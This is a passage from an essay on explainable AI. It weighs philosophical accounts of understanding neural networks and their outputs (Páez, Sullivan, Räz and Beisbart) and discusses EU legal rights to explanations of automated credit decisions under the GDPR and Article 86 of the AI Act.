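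The rest of the argument holds up well for the lender's network. The applicant can answer what-if questions exactly as far as she grasps the network. Learning the range of her formula lets her say which questions it answers, and learning about the gap lets her answer all of them. It is hard to construct a case in which someone understands an output but grasps nothing about how the model treats other inputs.

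But "some" understanding of the model may be very little. One formula covers half of all inputs to the small network, but Freeborn's account suggests that one formula might cover hardly any inputs to a large network. A person could then explain one output correctly and have learned almost nothing about the model. She would still satisfy Páez's conclusion, because even a small grasp of the model near one input counts as local understanding of it.

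Also, the argument implies that understanding an output requires some understanding of the model, but not that someone who understands the model can explain each output. The broker is therefore not a counterexample to it. Her case is a problem for the further claim that approximate models are necessary for understanding single decisions. The client with 0.95 and 0.4 needs to hear about the gap, which is the network's exact rule, and the broker's approximation of the whole network would mislead him.

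Both kinds of understanding also come in degrees, so whether the applicant understands the network is not a yes-or-no question. In Khalifa's terms, she grasps a small part of what explains the network's behaviour, and the broker grasps a different part less accurately. A person can therefore explain one output well while understanding the model only slightly, even if, as Páez holds, explaining an output always brings a little understanding of the model.

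### A theory of networks in general

Some researchers want to understand neural networks without explaining individual outputs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory is emerging and proposes the name "learning mechanics". The theory would describe how training changes a network and predict coarse statistics, such as how error falls as models and datasets grow. Its methods come from physics, where a theory of gases describes temperature and pressure but not the path of each molecule.

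According to the proposal, learning mechanics "will not and should not aim to describe everything." Its supporters also expect it to break down for many small or handmade networks. The lender's network is both small and handmade, so the theory may not apply to the one network in these examples that a person can understand completely.

A researcher with a mature theory of this kind could explain why a lender's model made fewer mistakes after training on twice as much data, but she could not tell a rejected applicant anything about his application. She has explanations of error rates and training, though not of outputs, so this is not a case of understanding without explanation. Khalifa could easily accept the case. It shows that explaining outputs is only one way to explain something about a network.

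Her understanding is also about networks in general, so she may know no more than the broker about how this lender's model treats low taxed incomes. Similarly, a biologist who knows how mammals keep warm may not know why a particular cat is ill. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares its project to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expects each to help the other. Most of the theory has yet to be developed. The paper calls present understanding "primitive" and acknowledges that theory has little influence on how engineers build networks day to day.

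One open question is why neural networks do so well on new examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on standard image collections after shuffling the labels so that they no longer matched the pictures. The networks still learned the training labels, which they could only do by memorising them. Networks of the same kind classify new pictures well when trained on the correct labels. So these networks can memorise all their training labels, yet they usually learn something more general. Researchers have since made progress on explaining why, mainly for simplified models.

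### Understanding the world through an opaque model

That open question matters to a dermatologist who hopes to learn about melanoma from a network. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that the dermatologist need not understand the network better than people currently do, and that she is limited instead by link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting the model to the disease.

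Part of the argument is that users can safely ignore some details of how a model works. A climate program may need to calculate factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A computer can do this in at least two ways, and the climate scientist doesn't need to know which one it uses. Sullivan makes the same point about Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In that model, counters of two colours stand on a board, and any counter with fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours in its own colour moves to an empty square. The board ends up segregated. Nobody has to follow individual counters to see how mild preferences could divide a city, but researchers needed evidence about why real people move to learn whether those preferences actually did.

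She grants that a model would teach us little if we knew only its inputs and outputs. But she argues that engineers know more than that about a neural network, because they know how they trained and tested it and can use methods such as saliency maps.

Her other argument compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One predicts melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is strong.
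- Deep Patient, which researchers trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. The link is weaker. The network had trouble predicting one common form of diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it so routinely that having had the test says little about a patient.
- The last guesses sexual orientation from faces on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight one in 91 per cent of pairs. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network was partly responding to grooming and to the way people pose for such photographs.

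Sullivan concludes that, of the three models, we can understand the most from the melanoma network and the least from the one that classifies faces, and that opacity cannot explain the difference because all three are opaque.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that these cases show only that the link matters. Because the three networks are equally opaque, comparing them can't show how much opacity limits understanding. Räz and Beisbart also reject the analogy with factorials, because everybody knows what a factorial is before the computer calculates one. Nobody has a comparable description of what makes an image a handwritten 7, and even at 28 by 28 pixels there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images. Schelling chose the rules for his counters, whereas a network's rules come from training.

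Their most important objection is that a network may predict well for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia model did with asthma. To rule this out, researchers have to learn which features the network uses, so link uncertainty is not independent of understanding the model. This seems right, since the evidence that the face network relied on grooming was evidence about the network, and it also broke the link to hormones.

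Sullivan's claim holds up better for weaker kinds of understanding, as Räz and Beisbart accept. An opaque network can add to a person's grasp of a subject by suggesting hypotheses and revealing correlations. A correlation between the look of a mole and cancer, for example, gives a doctor grounds to expect cancer and can explain why she orders a biopsy, but it doesn't explain why the mole became cancerous.

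Beisbart later looked for common ground by asking when a network's output that p enables someone to understand why p is the case. He combines the requirements of several philosophers. The person needs a largely correct explanation, must accept it on good grounds, and must be able to draw inferences from it. His example is a group of networks that predict the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their makers used hardly any meteorology. Such a network might contain an explanation of tomorrow's storm, but scientists typically don't know whether it does, so they can neither accept the explanation nor use it. They may still learn something that helps explain storms if they investigate the network thoroughly, which is close to what Sullivan had in mind.

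The separation also holds in the other direction, since a person can understand the lender's network completely and still not know why an applicant's two incomes differ.

### What a refused customer can demand

For the person affected by a decision, that one output matters more than the whole model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* notes that banks must be able to give a rejected loan applicant a clear reason, and that this is becoming harder as they adopt complex models. European judges have since had to decide what such a reason must contain.

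An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. Like the broker's client, she had information that pointed towards approval. The IDPC, the Maltese data protection authority, reports that an Austrian court found the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation requires. A court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what that information has to include.

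In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), decided on 27 February, the CJEU ruled that the customer can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

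This standard excludes two things the lender might send to the client along with 0.95 and 0.4. A printout of a large network's weights would be true, but the client could not follow it. The broker's rule is easy to follow, but it isn't the procedure the lender "actually applied", and it gets the client's case wrong. The lender needs an account that is both short and true, and one exists for this network. A lender whose model has no such account has a practical reason to take Rudin's advice and use a simpler model.

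The judges' suggestion about changed data works well for the client. The lender can truthfully tell him that any taxed income above 0.45 would have led to approval. He then understands the output about as well as Hills requires, though he understands almost nothing about the model.

It is less clear that he can challenge the decision. He may know somebody with a taxed income of 0.2 whom the network approved, and wonder why he needed more than twice as much. Once he hears that the gap decided it, he can reply that he changed jobs during the year. Beisbart and Räz suggest that a right to explanation is really a right to the reasons that justify a decision, and that giving those reasons takes some explanation of the decision but not a full account of how the model works. That fits this case. But if he suspects that the lender treats a whole group of people unfairly, an explanation of his own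 output will not settle it, and somebody has to examine how the model handles other applicants.

That person may have to be an official. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that wants to protect a trade secret must disclose it to an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. This could let an expert understand a model that the customer never sees.

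The right applies only when the decision is automated. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case, about the German agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision when a company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer someone a contract. A lender whose staff weigh the score against other evidence may therefore fall outside the rule.

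Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could cover such lenders. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The Act lists systems that judge creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A lender might claim that exception for a network that only compares stated with taxed income.

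It is unclear when people can start to use this right. An Austrian government guide, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gives the date as 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 86* page, which follows the amended Act, still includes the right. The postponement may not apply to it, because it is in the chapter on monitoring and remedies, separate from those duties. But it protects only people affected by high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that it has no effect until the rules for those systems apply.

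Article 86 requires less understanding of the model than the CJEU's ruling seems to. A loan officer who rejects the client with 0.95 and 0.4 after seeing his score would have to tell him what part the score played and what else counted. She could do that if she knew only that the network compares the two figures and that his were too far apart. If she knew only the broker's rule, she would wrongly tell him that the network had approved him.
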